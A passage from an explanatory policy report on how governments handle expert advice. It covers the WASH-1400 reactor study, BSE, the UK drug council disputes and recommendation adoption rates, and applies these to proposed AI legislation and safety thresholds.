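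The comparison with meteorites counted only deaths soon after the accident and left out cancers that might follow over decades. It also did not show how uncertain the figure was. The NRC was just as confident in its press release, which put the risk of death for someone living near a reactor at one in five billion a year and quoted the agency's chairman, who called the study "a soundly based and impressive work".

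According to *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979), people quoted the summary extensively as showing that reactors were extremely safe. The Environmental Protection Agency had worried about this and, according to notes kept by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), advised the NRC to control how its own staff used the study and "be quick to document its misuse by the public".

### The regulator takes back its endorsement

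Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings over the study, particularly its summary. In July 1977 the agency set up a seven-member group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The members included Frank von Hippel of Princeton, a critic of the nuclear industry's safety claims, and Walter Loewenstein of the electricity industry's research institute. The group reported in September 1978.

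Lewis's group could not tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the margins of error were "greatly understated". The data were often sparse, and some of the statistical methods were questionable. The group also saw no good way to quantify common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once. If two pumps each fail one time in 100, independently of each other, both fail one time in 10,000. If a fire also knocks out both pumps one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both is about eleven times as high. A fire caused this kind of failure in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, when a worker checking for air leaks with a candle ignited cables that served many of the safety systems.

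The group found that Rasmussen's staff had ignored or evaded some cogent criticisms of the draft, and it called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". Lewis told the commissioners that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe and should not have been attached to the study.

The NRC accepted the group's findings on 18 January 1979, in a policy statement that Hendrie (1979), then the agency's chairman, sent to three congressional committee chairmen. The commissioners withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary" and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. They told staff to send the statement and Lewis's report to everyone known to have received the study, and to include both documents with any further copies. Staff also had to check which licensing decisions had relied on the study's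 figures.

Few agencies have done so much to correct a document they had praised. The instruction about copies addressed a problem that a first-page disclaimer does not solve, since a summary can circulate without the rest of the report. But the withdrawal could not undo decisions that others had already made, such as Congress's extension of the Price-Anderson Act in December 1975, two months after the study came out.

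The withdrawal was itself misreported. The headline of Science News' *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979) referred to the whole study. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast from the same month, reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had withdrawn its endorsement of "a 1975 report". The NRC had to tell one correspondent that it had accepted Lewis's report but had not withdrawn its support for WASH-1400. The commissioners had disowned the summary and the overall risk figure, but they wanted staff to keep using the parts of the study that rested on adequate data.

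### The method returns

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. American commercial reactors had by then run for a combined 400 to 500 years. Rasmussen's figure implied a 2 to 2.5 per cent chance of a melt in that time. A single accident cannot disprove such an estimate, but it gave people another reason to share Lewis's doubts about its precision.

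The Three Mile Island accident also made the study look better. Regulators had long concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident was a small leak made worse by human error. The presidential commission that investigated it and a separate inquiry for the NRC both called for the agency to make more use of the study's method, probabilistic risk assessment.

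The commissioners' instructions of January 1979 had already allowed staff to use the technique to compare designs or rank a plant's weak points, but not to make the study's probabilities the main basis of any decision. An error that affects two designs equally matters less in deciding which is safer. In 1986 the NRC adopted numerical safety goals, and two years later it asked the operator of every plant to search it for weaknesses. A new study of five plants, completed in 1990, gave much more attention to uncertainty. In 1995 the agency adopted a policy of using the technique in all its regulation, as far as the data and methods allowed.

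WASH-1400 therefore failed to reassure, although its method succeeded. An agency can later withdraw its endorsement of a study, in whole or in part. If the NRC had endorsed the method in 1975 but not the comparison with meteorites, it would have had much less to withdraw.

### Half of a finding about beef

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. It spread through feed made partly from the remains of other cattle. In early 1988, a senior official at the agriculture ministry wrote to colleagues that "we do not know whether (BSE) can be passed to humans", according to the European Environment Agency. He added that there was no evidence that people could be infected, but that officials could not rule out a risk.

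That spring ministers asked Sir Richard Southwood, professor of zoology at Oxford, to lead a working party of four on the disease. In June the group advised the government to destroy cattle that showed symptoms, and the government began doing so in August. The full report came out in February 1989. Southwood and his colleagues reasoned mainly from scrapie, a similar disease that British sheep had carried for more than two centuries with no sign that it harmed people. If BSE was scrapie in a new host, it would probably be harmless to people too. They judged the risk to humans remote, but wrote that if they were wrong the implications would be "extremely serious".

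The second statement mattered because the first, that the risk was remote, rested on an analogy. No test could reliably find infected cattle before they fell ill, so people were eating some of them. A human form of the disease might take years to appear, so the absence of patients in 1989 proved very little. Together, the two statements gave ministers a strong reason to spend money on precautions, which the first alone did not.

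The government acted more cautiously than it spoke. Southwood's group had suggested keeping the riskiest organs out of baby food only, which may have made its warning seem theoretical. In November 1989 ministers went further and banned brain, spinal cord and some other offal from all human food, but they kept saying in public that beef was safe. When a cat died of a similar disease in May 1990, John Gummer, the agriculture minister, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

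According to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*, the official inquiry into BSE concluded that Keith Meldrum, the chief veterinary officer, should not have let Gummer think that the cat's illness was unlikely to be connected with the cattle disease. The case suggested that BSE could infect a species that scrapie was not known to infect, which weakened the comparison with scrapie on which Southwood's reassurance depended.

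The BSE Inquiry, led by the senior judge Lord Phillips, published its report in October 2000. It summarised the government's message over ten years as being that there was no evidence that humans could catch BSE, that it was most unlikely to pose any risk to them, and that it was safe to eat beef. The first claim is very close to what the official had written in 1988, but leaves out his qualification. The inquiry found that people had often cited Southwood's report as though it had established scientifically that the risk was remote, when it had offered a provisional opinion.

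The BSE Inquiry found that ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and feared that the public would overreact. It did not conclude that they had lied. Their fear was understandable, because many farmers' livelihoods depended on demand for beef. But the government had failed to explain the possible danger to the people who had to carry out its precautions. A slaughterhouse worker who has heard only that beef is safe will see little point in removing every piece of spinal cord. In 1995, inspectors found spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had been passed as fit to eat.

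According to The Scientist's *BSE inquiry out in the open*, ministers reacted to proven facts and not to scientific suspicions, so they ignored early warnings that nobody could yet substantiate. In a Commons debate on the BSE inquiry's findings, reported in Hansard (2001), a speaker complained that the official line had made no allowance for any other view.

On 20 March 1996 Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and had probably caught it from BSE. The European Union banned exports of British beef within a week. There had been more than 80 cases by September 2000, and the British total eventually reached 178. The government's scientific advisers thought the first patients had most likely been infected before the offal ban of 1989, so the reassurance of the 1990s probably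 did not cause those infections. But it left people feeling betrayed and weakened the ban, which would have protected them better if slaughterhouses had taken it seriously.

Ministers accepted Southwood's report and cited it for years, but they endorsed only parts of it. Gladstone's action plan concedes that no direct evidence shows a future AGI to be either dangerous or safe, and that concession could be used just as selectively. A politician could mislead people by accurately quoting only one half of it.

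### Cannabis and the council

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 puts illegal drugs into Classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. Before ministers move a drug into, out of or between classes, they must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a body of scientists, doctors and others with relevant experience. The Act does not require them to follow the council's advice.

David Blunkett, then home secretary, moved cannabis from Class B to Class C in 2004. In 2007 Gordon Brown's government asked the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs to review that decision, partly because skunk, a stronger form of the drug, had come to dominate the market. The council advised leaving cannabis in Class C, but in May 2008 the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, announced that it would return to Class B. The change took effect in January 2009. Dyer (2008) reported in *Government tightens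 rules on cannabis despite recommendation not to do so* that it raised the maximum sentence for possession from two years to five. According to New Law Journal's *Cannabis crackdown* (2008), no government had overruled the council for 30 years, and ministers admitted that fewer people were using the drug.

Before the decision, Evan Harris, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked Smith why the government consulted the council if it had already made up its mind. Smith replied, according to Hansard, that "it is of course for advisers to advise" and for an elected government to decide. Sir Michael Rawlins, who chaired the council at the time, agreed that ministers could accept or reject its advice, according to a newspaper story reposted by the Media Awareness Project as *Cannabis Goes Back to Class B Despite Drug Experts' Verdict*. But he thought cannabis was more a public health problem than a criminal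 justice one.

Smith's reason was consistent with the evidence. She told Parliament that she made "no apology for erring on the side of caution", as Community Care reported. In the Home Office announcement carried by Scoop, she cited the council's own report to support the point that stronger cannabis may do more harm to mental health. She and the council largely agreed about what was known but disagreed about how severely to punish people while the rest remained uncertain.

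Ministers also argue that harm is not the only ground for classifying a drug. A drug's class sets maximum sentences and shows police and courts how seriously Parliament regards it. Ministers may therefore consider nuisance in public places, the message a change would send to young people, and what voters will accept, none of which a pharmacologist can settle. The council's critics can add that the 1971 Act itself refers to drugs whose misuse causes "a social problem", which is wider than medical harm. However, five years in prison is a severe penalty to justify by the message it sends. If the classes stop matching users' experience, even accurate official warnings may lose credibility.

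### The dismissal of David Nutt

David Nutt, a professor of psychopharmacology at Bristol, took over from Rawlins as chairman late in 2008. In an academic article published in January 2009, he compared ecstasy with horse riding to show that society judges drugs by a different standard from other dangerous pastimes. He estimated that riding caused serious harm about once in 350 outings, and ecstasy about once in 10,000 uses. Smith reprimanded him. In February the government rejected the council's advice to move ecstasy from Class A to Class B.

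In July Nutt lectured at King's College London on how the government classified drugs, and in October a research centre published the lecture as a briefing paper. According to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Prof David Nutt sacked from Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*, he cited research that ranked alcohol as more harmful than most Class B drugs and every Class C drug. He also accused Smith of distorting scientific research. On 30 October Alan Johnson, who had succeeded her as home secretary, asked him to resign.

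Johnson told the Commons that the chairman's role was "to advise rather than criticise Government policy on drugs", as quoted in The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*. He complained that Nutt had started a national debate without notifying the Home Office. He later conceded that the Home Office and the council's secretariat had known about the article and the lecture in advance, according to a Guardian story quoted in Lib Dem Voice's *Alan Johnson rejects Evan Harris’ claim that he misled MPs over Nutt*. Civitas' *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt’s Resignation?* (2009) defended the dismissal, arguing that it did not suppress free speech because Nutt had accepted terms when he became chairman.

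Nutt replied that ministers had overstepped by "making scientific decisions before they've even consulted with their experts", The Independent reported. Five members of the council resigned in protest, according to Evan Harris in *Scientific advisors lash out at the government*. Polly Taylor, the council's veterinary member, left the following March. She argued in *Drug adviser Dr Polly Taylor’s full resignation letter from the ACMD* that Nutt had lost his post for an academic lecture that repeated the council's existing advice.

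Johnson was reasonably worried about a chairman campaigning against his department, since ministers might stop confiding in such a chairman. But it is hard to answer Taylor's point that the public will hear only the government's side if advisers may not repeat advice that ministers have rejected. The Act's duty to consult the council did not protect Nutt, because ministers remained free to replace its chairman.

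The dispute led to new rules. Senior scientists drafted a set of principles within days of the dismissal. The Commons Science and Technology Committee collected letters from Johnson, Nutt and two government scientists, and expected to use them in responding to the principles, according to UK Parliament's *Home Secretary responds to MPs on sacking of Professor Nutt* (2009). The government adopted its own version in March 2010. It allows independent advisers to speak publicly about their work, even when that work conflicts with government policy. Ministers should not prejudge advice or reject it before publication, and should explain publicly when they decide against it. Advisers should respect ministers' right to take other factors into account. The Ministerial Code tells ministers to have regard to the principles, but they are not law, and a scientist could not rely on them alone to win back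 a post.

### Laughing gas

Nitrous oxide became a test of these rules in 2023. Supplying the gas as a drug was already illegal, but possessing it was not. The Home Office had asked the council in October 2021 whether to control the gas under the 1971 Act. On 7 February 2023 the Home Office asked for a faster answer that also covered anti-social behaviour, and the council gave the public two weeks to send in evidence.

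The ACMD's *Nitrous oxide* (2023) contained evidence on both sides. The share of people aged 16 to 24 who had used the gas in the past year had fallen from nearly 9 per cent before the pandemic to 3.9 per cent. The gas had featured in 56 deaths in England and Wales over 20 years, compared with 2,041 for benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives already in Class C. But heavy use can damage the spinal cord, and one London hospital trust had seen 32 patients with nerve symptoms in 2022, up from four in 2020.

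The council advised against controlling nitrous oxide because the harms did not justify it, the penalties would be disproportionate, and the change could burden the many hospitals, caterers and manufacturers who use the gas lawfully. It recommended restricting direct sales and large canisters instead. It also found "no substantive evidence of links between nitrous oxide and anti-social behaviour".

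Chris Philp, the policing minister, rejected the main recommendation within weeks. In *Nitrous oxide* (Philp, 2023), he wrote that the government had "full confidence" in the council's scientific advice, but that ministers were expected "to take a broader view". He cited police officers' accounts, constituents' complaints to MPs, and the public's dislike of visible drug use. The government announced the ban as part of a plan against anti-social behaviour, according to Drink and Drugs News' *Government bans nitrous oxide*. Ministers had been considering the ban before the council reported, according to the BBC's *Nitrous oxide*. Possession for use as a drug became an offence on 8 November 2023.

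Philp followed the 2010 principles by waiting for the report and giving his reasons in writing, but his reasons are weaker than Smith's on cannabis. A minister may weigh public dislike of drug use in parks, which is a political consideration. But whether the gas causes anti-social behaviour is a factual question that the Home Office had put to the council, and Philp answered it differently based on anecdotes. The British principles call only for an explanation of that part of the decision, whereas an American court reviewing an air-quality limit would have wanted a scientific reason.

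The council's work still had some effect. The minister promised to consult on protecting lawful uses, as it had advised, and replied to its other six recommendations in June, in the Home Office's *The Government’s response to recommendations 2 to 7* (2023). He later agreed to assess what the ban achieved (Philp, *Government response ACMD advice on scheduling and lawful access to nitrous oxide*). The council had to help implement a policy it had opposed. That summer, ACMD members warned that the regulations under the 1971 Act had never covered a gas before.

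The government heard the council's advice but did not endorse it, even when the minister praised its quality. Ministers do accept the council's advice on other drugs. In *Response letter from Sarah Jones to the ACMD*, a later minister agreed to keep synthetic cathinones, a family of stimulants, in Class B. That advice supported strict control, whereas on cannabis, ecstasy and nitrous oxide the council had asked ministers to be more lenient than they wished.

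## How often recommendations are answered, accepted and carried out

British ministers have followed the drug council's advice on some substances and rejected it on others. Such cases cannot show how often advice succeeds in general, partly because people are more likely to write about a public quarrel than a report that officials quietly filed. Counting recommendations avoids that problem. Two well-known counts give success rates of about 40 per cent for British parliamentary committees and 77 per cent for the American government's auditors, but this doesn't mean that American officials take more advice than British ones.

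### Four counts

Select committees are groups of British legislators who examine the government's work. Meghan Benton and Meg Russell of University College London studied seven of them with help from House of Commons staff, and interviewed more than 50 people in Parliament and government. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of house of commons select committees*, select committees probably made almost 40,000 recommendations and conclusions between 1997 and 2010, about 19,000 of them aimed at central government. The government accepted about 40 per cent of recommendations and carried out a similar proportion.

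The second figure appears to be a share of all recommendations rather than of the accepted ones. If it were a share of the accepted ones, only 16 per cent of all recommendations (40 per cent of 40 per cent) would have been implemented, yet about a third of the calls for significant change succeeded, and calls for small changes did better. The accepted and implemented recommendations also need not be the same, because a minister can accept a proposal and then drop it, or refuse one and adopt it two years later under another name.

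The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for the United States Congress. Its *Performance and Accountability Report* for the year to September 2025 puts the share of past recommendations implemented at 77 per cent, just below the target of 80. The rise from 70 per cent the year before does not necessarily mean that agencies improved, because GAO had started to count recommendations implemented within five years instead of four. It made the change because the problems agencies faced had become more complex and often involved several agencies.

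GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* gives another 77 per cent figure, for recommendations made since 2011 on wasteful overlap between federal programmes. By March 2026, Congress and the agencies had addressed 1,662 of these 2,148 recommendations "fully or partially". Counting only those fully addressed, the figure is 72 per cent. The count also has no five-year limit, so some recommendations had been open for much longer than others.

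Nobody has kept the records needed to calculate a similar rate for Britain's public inquiries, which ministers set up after disasters and scandals. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, reviewed the 68 inquiries active between 1990 and 2017. They made 2,625 recommendations, an average of almost 39 each, according to Warwick (2024), who wrote that without formal tracking it was hard to tell which of these the government had carried out. The institute's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* reports that select committees gave dedicated oversight to the follow-up of only six of the 68 inquiries.

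The Department of Health published an interim plan within a month of the report of the inquiry into failures of care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, and a detailed two-volume plan nine months later. The Institute for Government found implementation elsewhere "patchy", after more than half a billion pounds had been spent on inquiries. The House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee made the same complaint in *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024). In the *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report*, UK ministers promised to examine how to make the handling of accepted recommendations more transparent.

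Temporary commissions resemble the groups that write AI risk studies more closely than auditors do. In *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, Tama (2011) analysed all 51 commissions that reported on American national security between 1981 and 2006, using two measures of impact that he devised. He studied which commissions change policy, rather than what share of their proposals the government adopts. He expected a commission to have more influence if it followed a crisis, was created by the executive branch or had a narrow task. He also tested the rival idea that expertise matters most. The subtitle of his book, *How Commissions Can Drive Change During Crises*, gives his general answer.

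A crisis can lead to both a commission and a new law, which makes it harder to tell whether the commission caused the law. Legislators who have just seen an attack may be ready to act whatever the commission recommends. Tama used case studies as well as statistics to test whether commissions rarely cause policy to change. Congress adopted many proposals from the AI commission it created in 2018, which lacked all three of the advantages he listed, but one exception does not refute a statistical tendency.

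| Who gave the advice | Sample and period | What counted as success | Result | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK select committees | Seven committees, 1997–2010 | The government accepted the recommendation, or implemented it | About 40% on each measure | Nuffield Foundation |
| US Government Accountability Office | Past recommendations, as measured in the 2025 financial year | Agencies implemented the recommendation within five years | 77% | GAO |
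| UK public inquiries | 68 inquiries, 1990–2017 | A select committee gave the inquiry dedicated oversight | 6 of 68, or about 9% | Institute for Government |
| US national security commissions | All 51 that reported, 1981–2006 | The commission had an impact on policy, on two measures | A test of which kinds of commission have more impact | Tama |

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The 9 per cent for inquiries is hard to compare with the other figures because it measures Parliament's attention rather than the government's compliance. The 40 and 77 per cent figures are almost as hard to compare with each other, though they look more alike.

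GAO has several advantages in getting its recommendations carried out that a contractor such as Gladstone lacks. It is a permanent office and generally checks its open recommendations at least once a year. In 2025 it sent letters to the heads of 31 departments and agencies about the ones it considered most important. Congress, which controls the agencies' budgets, requests nearly all of GAO's work.

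The recommendations also differ in difficulty. GAO's example of its method is an agency that reduces a programme's costs by changing a business practice, which an agency can often do without a new law. Select committees more often deal with policy, although only about a fifth of the recommendations that Benton and Russell studied concerned the government's flagship policies. Around 40 per cent called for either a small change or for the government to continue what it was already doing.

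An adviser can raise its success rate by asking for less, because a minor recommendation counts as much as a major one. Gladstone's proposals to train officials and to create an agency that licenses AI developers would each count as one recommendation. A government that trained some officials and ignored the licensing proposal would score 50 per cent on the two, even though it had avoided nearly everything that would require spending or lose it political support.

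Who decides whether a recommendation has succeeded also matters. GAO's staff examine documents before they accept that an agency has acted, which is better than taking the agency's word for it. But GAO also uses the result to judge its own performance, so it has some reason to be generous. It did publish a figure below its own target, which is mildly reassuring. The American AI commission likewise counted its own 19 successes. Benton and Russell were from outside government, though they worked with the staff of the committees they were assessing.

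### A hypothetical report with 50 recommendations

None of these rates measures how much a government did because of the advice. Suppose an expert panel on AI makes 50 recommendations, ministers accept 20, and the government carries out 12 of those. If officials had already planned 9 of the 12 before the panel first met, the panel could have prompted at most 3.

| Measure of success | Recommendations | Share of the original 50 |
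|---|---|---|
| Ministers accepted it | 20 | 40% |
| The government carried it out | 12 | 24% |
| The government carried it out because of the panel | 3 | 6% |

The success rate falls from 40 per cent to 24 per cent to 6 per cent, and all three figures are correct. A minister could also truthfully say that the government had delivered 12 of the 20 recommendations it accepted, or 60 per cent, and a critic could reply that it had acted on the panel's advice in three cases out of 50.

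The lowest figure may understate the panel's influence. Governments abandon many of their plans, and some of the 9 might have been lost in the next round of budget cuts if a minister had not been able to cite the panel, which would deserve some credit for those. Ministers may also take up one of the 30 rejected recommendations after an accident, long after the count ends. And the 3 could matter more than the other 47 together if one of them is a law requiring companies to test their models before release.

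Finding out which recommended actions officials had already planned takes much more work than counting acceptances. A researcher has to compare the recommendations with plans and budgets from before the study began, and interview the people who made the decisions. GAO does something like this for the benefits it claims. Its staff must document "a cause-and-effect relationship" between GAO's work and a benefit before counting it towards the total, which was $62.7 billion in 2025. The 77 per cent is a separate measure, which shows only that agencies acted.

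### Uses that the counts miss

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who began writing about the uses of research in the 1970s, argued that officials seldom simply do what a study recommends. They may use research to make a decision or to justify one they have already made. Often the research gradually changes how they understand a problem, and nobody can trace its effect to a particular decision.

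Adoption rates are a suitable measure of the first of these uses, but they also count many cases of the second as successes, such as the 9 recommendations in the example that officials had already planned. A report that only justifies a decision may still help a minister overcome opposition, even though the policy was not the experts' idea.

Changes in understanding hardly appear in the counts. The International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations, so it has no adoption rate. If lawmakers in several countries nevertheless adopted its way of classifying risks, it had more influence than many reports with a respectable adoption rate. Benton and Russell identified seven kinds of influence beyond the acceptance of recommendations. According to the Nuffield Foundation, they include drawing evidence together, changing ministers' priorities, and "generating fear". A department that expects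 hostile questions from a committee may correct a fault before anyone recommends doing so, in which case the committee has succeeded without a recommendation that could be counted.

An adviser whose every proposal failed can still claim to have changed the debate, and that claim is hard to disprove. Such claims are credible mainly when there is evidence to check, such as a phrase that legislators copied or an official who remembers changing their mind.

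### Britain's two-month convention

By convention, the British government replies to a select committee's report within two months. No statute sets this deadline and no court will enforce it, but a committee that gets no answer can write to the minister, call the minister to a hearing, or complain in public. In the United States, a statute gives the president a year to answer some advisory committees.

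Two UK parliamentary committees called for a law on AI in the autumn of 2026. No minister commissioned either report, so it would be wrong to say that the UK government had called for AI legislation. It would be nearly as wrong to say that Parliament had, because neither House had voted for the proposals.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, opened its inquiry in July 2025. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings, including one with the minister for AI. On 14 September 2026 it published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which concluded that existing law was "patchy and confused" and that developers could too easily pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems. The report called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

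Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 59 numbered findings in the report, made up of 39 conclusions and 20 recommendations. The government can carry out only the recommendations, many of which describe the proposed bill. The bill would require approval before anyone could supply or use systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and it would ban some uses, such as inferring people's emotions. The committee would also prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and serious harm, including any that could escape human control.

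The reply was due in mid-November. By late that month, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline had passed "with no commitments". This could mean that ministers had not answered, or that they had answered but promised nothing. Privacy International is a campaign group that had given evidence to the inquiry and wanted a bill, so it was not neutral. It and other groups wrote to the prime minister and the minister for AI in protest. The deadline still had some value because it gave campaigners a date after which they could accuse the government of failing to act.

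The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the second report, *Guardrails for Growth*, on 18 November 2026. It focused more on the safety of the most capable models. SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, lists the ten weaknesses the committee told ministers to address, including the lack of any legal power to inspect models, the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims, and poor protection for whistleblowers. The AI Security Institute tests models only when companies agree. The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a separate regulator that could pause dangerous training or block a release. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, using technical evidence from the institute.

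Under the same convention, ministers should answer by about 18 January 2027. They may find some of the report easy to accept. The committee also asked them to publish, within three months, their aims for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and anyone will be able to check whether they did. Their reply on the bill could be much vaguer. If they write that they will legislate "when parliamentary time allows", one researcher might count that as an acceptance and another might count it as a polite refusal.

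Even a new law would be hard to count as a recommendation carried out. Rijo points out that the government had promised legislation on the most powerful AI models in the King's Speech of July 2024, more than two years before either report. If ministers introduced a bill in 2027, each committee could credit its own report, and the government could say it was keeping its promise. A bill might also satisfy only one committee. It could create a regulator with power to pause training, one of the Commons committee's main demands, but leave out the ban on inferring emotions that the Joint Committee wanted.

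## Should expert findings bind a government?

A low adoption rate is a fault only if governments should follow more of the advice they receive. Some people think findings should inform officials but never oblige them to act. Others would let officials depart from a finding if they explain why. A more ambitious proposal is to write the consequences of certain findings into law in advance, so that a test result triggers a restriction without any further decision.

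### Acceptable risk is not a finding

Suppose a panel finds that releasing a certain AI model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping somebody start an epidemic. Even if the figure is correct, a minister's decision on whether to allow the release also depends on what the model is good for, who would suffer the harm, and how much danger people will accept for benefits of that size. Scientists have no special authority on those questions, and voters cannot remove them if they answer badly.

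The Commons committee that called for an AI safety bill in November 2026 proposed this division, with ministers deciding what risk is acceptable and the AI Security Institute handling the evidence. According to SCL, the committee had heard that companies currently apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Its proposal would therefore transfer the choice of thresholds from companies, rather than scientists, to ministers.

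Experts also make mistakes, and a binding rule would give their mistakes legal force. The British offal ban of 1989 went further than Southwood advised, and ministers would have found it harder to justify if the law had bound them to his finding that cattle disease posed only a remote risk to people. A commissioner can also choose experts for their views. If the American climate review had bound the EPA, the Energy Secretary would in effect have chosen the rule when he chose the five experts who wrote the review.

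In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Roger Pielke describes four roles an expert can take, which he first set out in his book *The Honest Broker*. A "pure scientist" stays out of policy, and Pielke doubts that any exist. A "science arbiter" answers a decision-maker's factual questions. An "issue advocate" tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option. An "honest broker" sets out the options and leaves the choice open, as a travel website does with flights. Pielke thinks individuals can seldom arbitrate or broker well on a contested subject, because everyone has biases and limited knowledge, so he prefers committees for both roles.

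In Pielke's terms, the Gladstone report was issue advocacy, since it argued openly for a licensing agency, and the International AI Safety Report comes closest to science arbitration. Pielke accepts advocacy but objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which an expert presents a political preference as though it were science. He thought this form common (Pielke 2007). Binding findings would make it more tempting, because an expert who wanted a ban could word the case for it as a finding instead of having to persuade a minister.

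Other scholars doubt that an honest broker can exist. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an article from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), discusses the political scientist Charles Lindblom's view that all analysis serves some interests over others. Lindblom preferred "thoughtful partisanship", in which analysts acknowledge whose values guide them but still try to help solve the common problem. Pielke's own examples lend this some support. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that he accuses even the IPCC of stealth advocacy through assumptions in its analysis. If he is right about a body with so many rounds of review, a small AI panel is unlikely to do better.

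Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, questions whether anyone can draw the line between science and policy in advance. In *The Fifth Branch*, she examined the scientists who advise American federal agencies and asked how to give them a stronger voice without handing them too much control over policy. In her later summary, *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she describes the boundary as something that advisers and officials create as they give and take advice. She observes that scientists, officials and interest groups also fight over it, using the words "science" and "policy" to claim the right to interpret the evidence.

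Any law that made expert findings binding would need somebody to decide which statements counted as findings. A company's engineers might call "this model is safe enough to release" a technical finding, while a campaigner might call it a political judgment. Whoever decided would hold much of the power the law was meant to give to the experts.

Jasanoff's argument also makes it harder for ministers to claim that they overrule experts only on questions of value. The policing minister who rejected the drug council's advice on laughing gas, for example, was partly disputing a fact. If officials can relabel a factual dispute as a policy choice, they can ignore evidence without saying so.

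### Making officials explain

If officials had to give reasons for rejecting expert findings, a minister who allowed the release of a model that experts consider dangerous would have to say either that the evidence is wrong or that the risk is worth taking. Other scientists could check a claim about the evidence, and voters could judge a decision to accept the risk. The minister would still make the decision, just as the EPA kept the authority to set the limit on fine particles after it lost in court.

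The duty slows regulation, however. Nearly two and a half years passed between the EPA's decision on fine particles and the court's ruling, and nearly four more before the agency set a new limit. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. If a regulator takes a year to draft its reasons, the developer may already have replaced the model they concern. A law could reduce the problem by letting a regulator impose a short restriction first and explain it within weeks.

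Litigation lengthens the delay and can make the evidence less credible. In Jasanoff's account of rule-making, opponents take scientific claims apart, "threatening the cognitive authority of science", and the regulator must then build a plausible scientific case for its decision. Every study of AI risk has weaknesses, and a large developer can afford to hire experts to list them. A regulator that expects this may prefer to make no rule.

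Officials can also learn to give empty reasons, such as "Ministers must take a broader view", which could be used to reject almost any report. One test is whether the explanation would still make sense in reply to a different study. Courts can apply a version of this test, as the American judges did when they asked for a scientific answer to scientific advice, but under a parliamentary convention only legislators and the press can apply it.

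The effect on the advisers is harder to predict. Experts who know that lawyers will examine every sentence may hedge until their findings have little content, although the ozone case suggested that they may instead be tempted to sound too certain. Publishing their disagreements would help prevent both. It would also partly answer the question Jasanoff (2013) raised in *Watching the Watchers* about who holds scientific advisers to the high standards of reasoning that they are supposed to demand of politicians.

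These objections are good grounds for keeping the duty narrow but weaker grounds for having none, because without it officials could depart from the evidence for reasons nobody else can examine. The duty could apply only to findings that the experts have labelled as findings, and let officials reply briefly by a set date.

### Deciding before the result is known

An automatic trigger would leave the value judgment to elected officials but require them to make it earlier. For example, legislators might decide that if a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without help, its developer must withhold it until stronger safeguards are in place. They would set the limit before they knew which company would exceed it, and so before that company had a reason to lobby for an exception.

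AI developers already make promises of this form, called if-then commitments. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that new models had crossed one of their thresholds, according to Bengio and colleagues. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI executive told MPs that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. That decision was costly, which is some evidence that internal tests can influence a company. But OpenAI chose the tests and judged the result, and no law would have stopped it from releasing the model.

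OpenAI has itself called for national rules, including independent assessments and rules on when development should slow or stop. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that this would serve OpenAI's own interests, since a rich company can afford compulsory testing more easily than its smaller rivals.

Laws in the EU and California already have a simple trigger for extra duties, which apply to models trained with more than a certain number of operations. Developers can count operations fairly reliably, but the count is becoming a worse guide to danger because developers can now also improve a model after training, by using more computing power when it answers, as Bengio and colleagues report. A trigger tied to the danger itself would have to depend on what the model can do, which requires a measurement that everyone accepts and a tester the developer does not control.

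### What a common threshold would measure

The leading AI companies measure different things when they set risk thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their policies on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish. Google DeepMind's concerns how much extra harm would follow. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had left its cyber threshold undecided and then dropped the category in February 2026.

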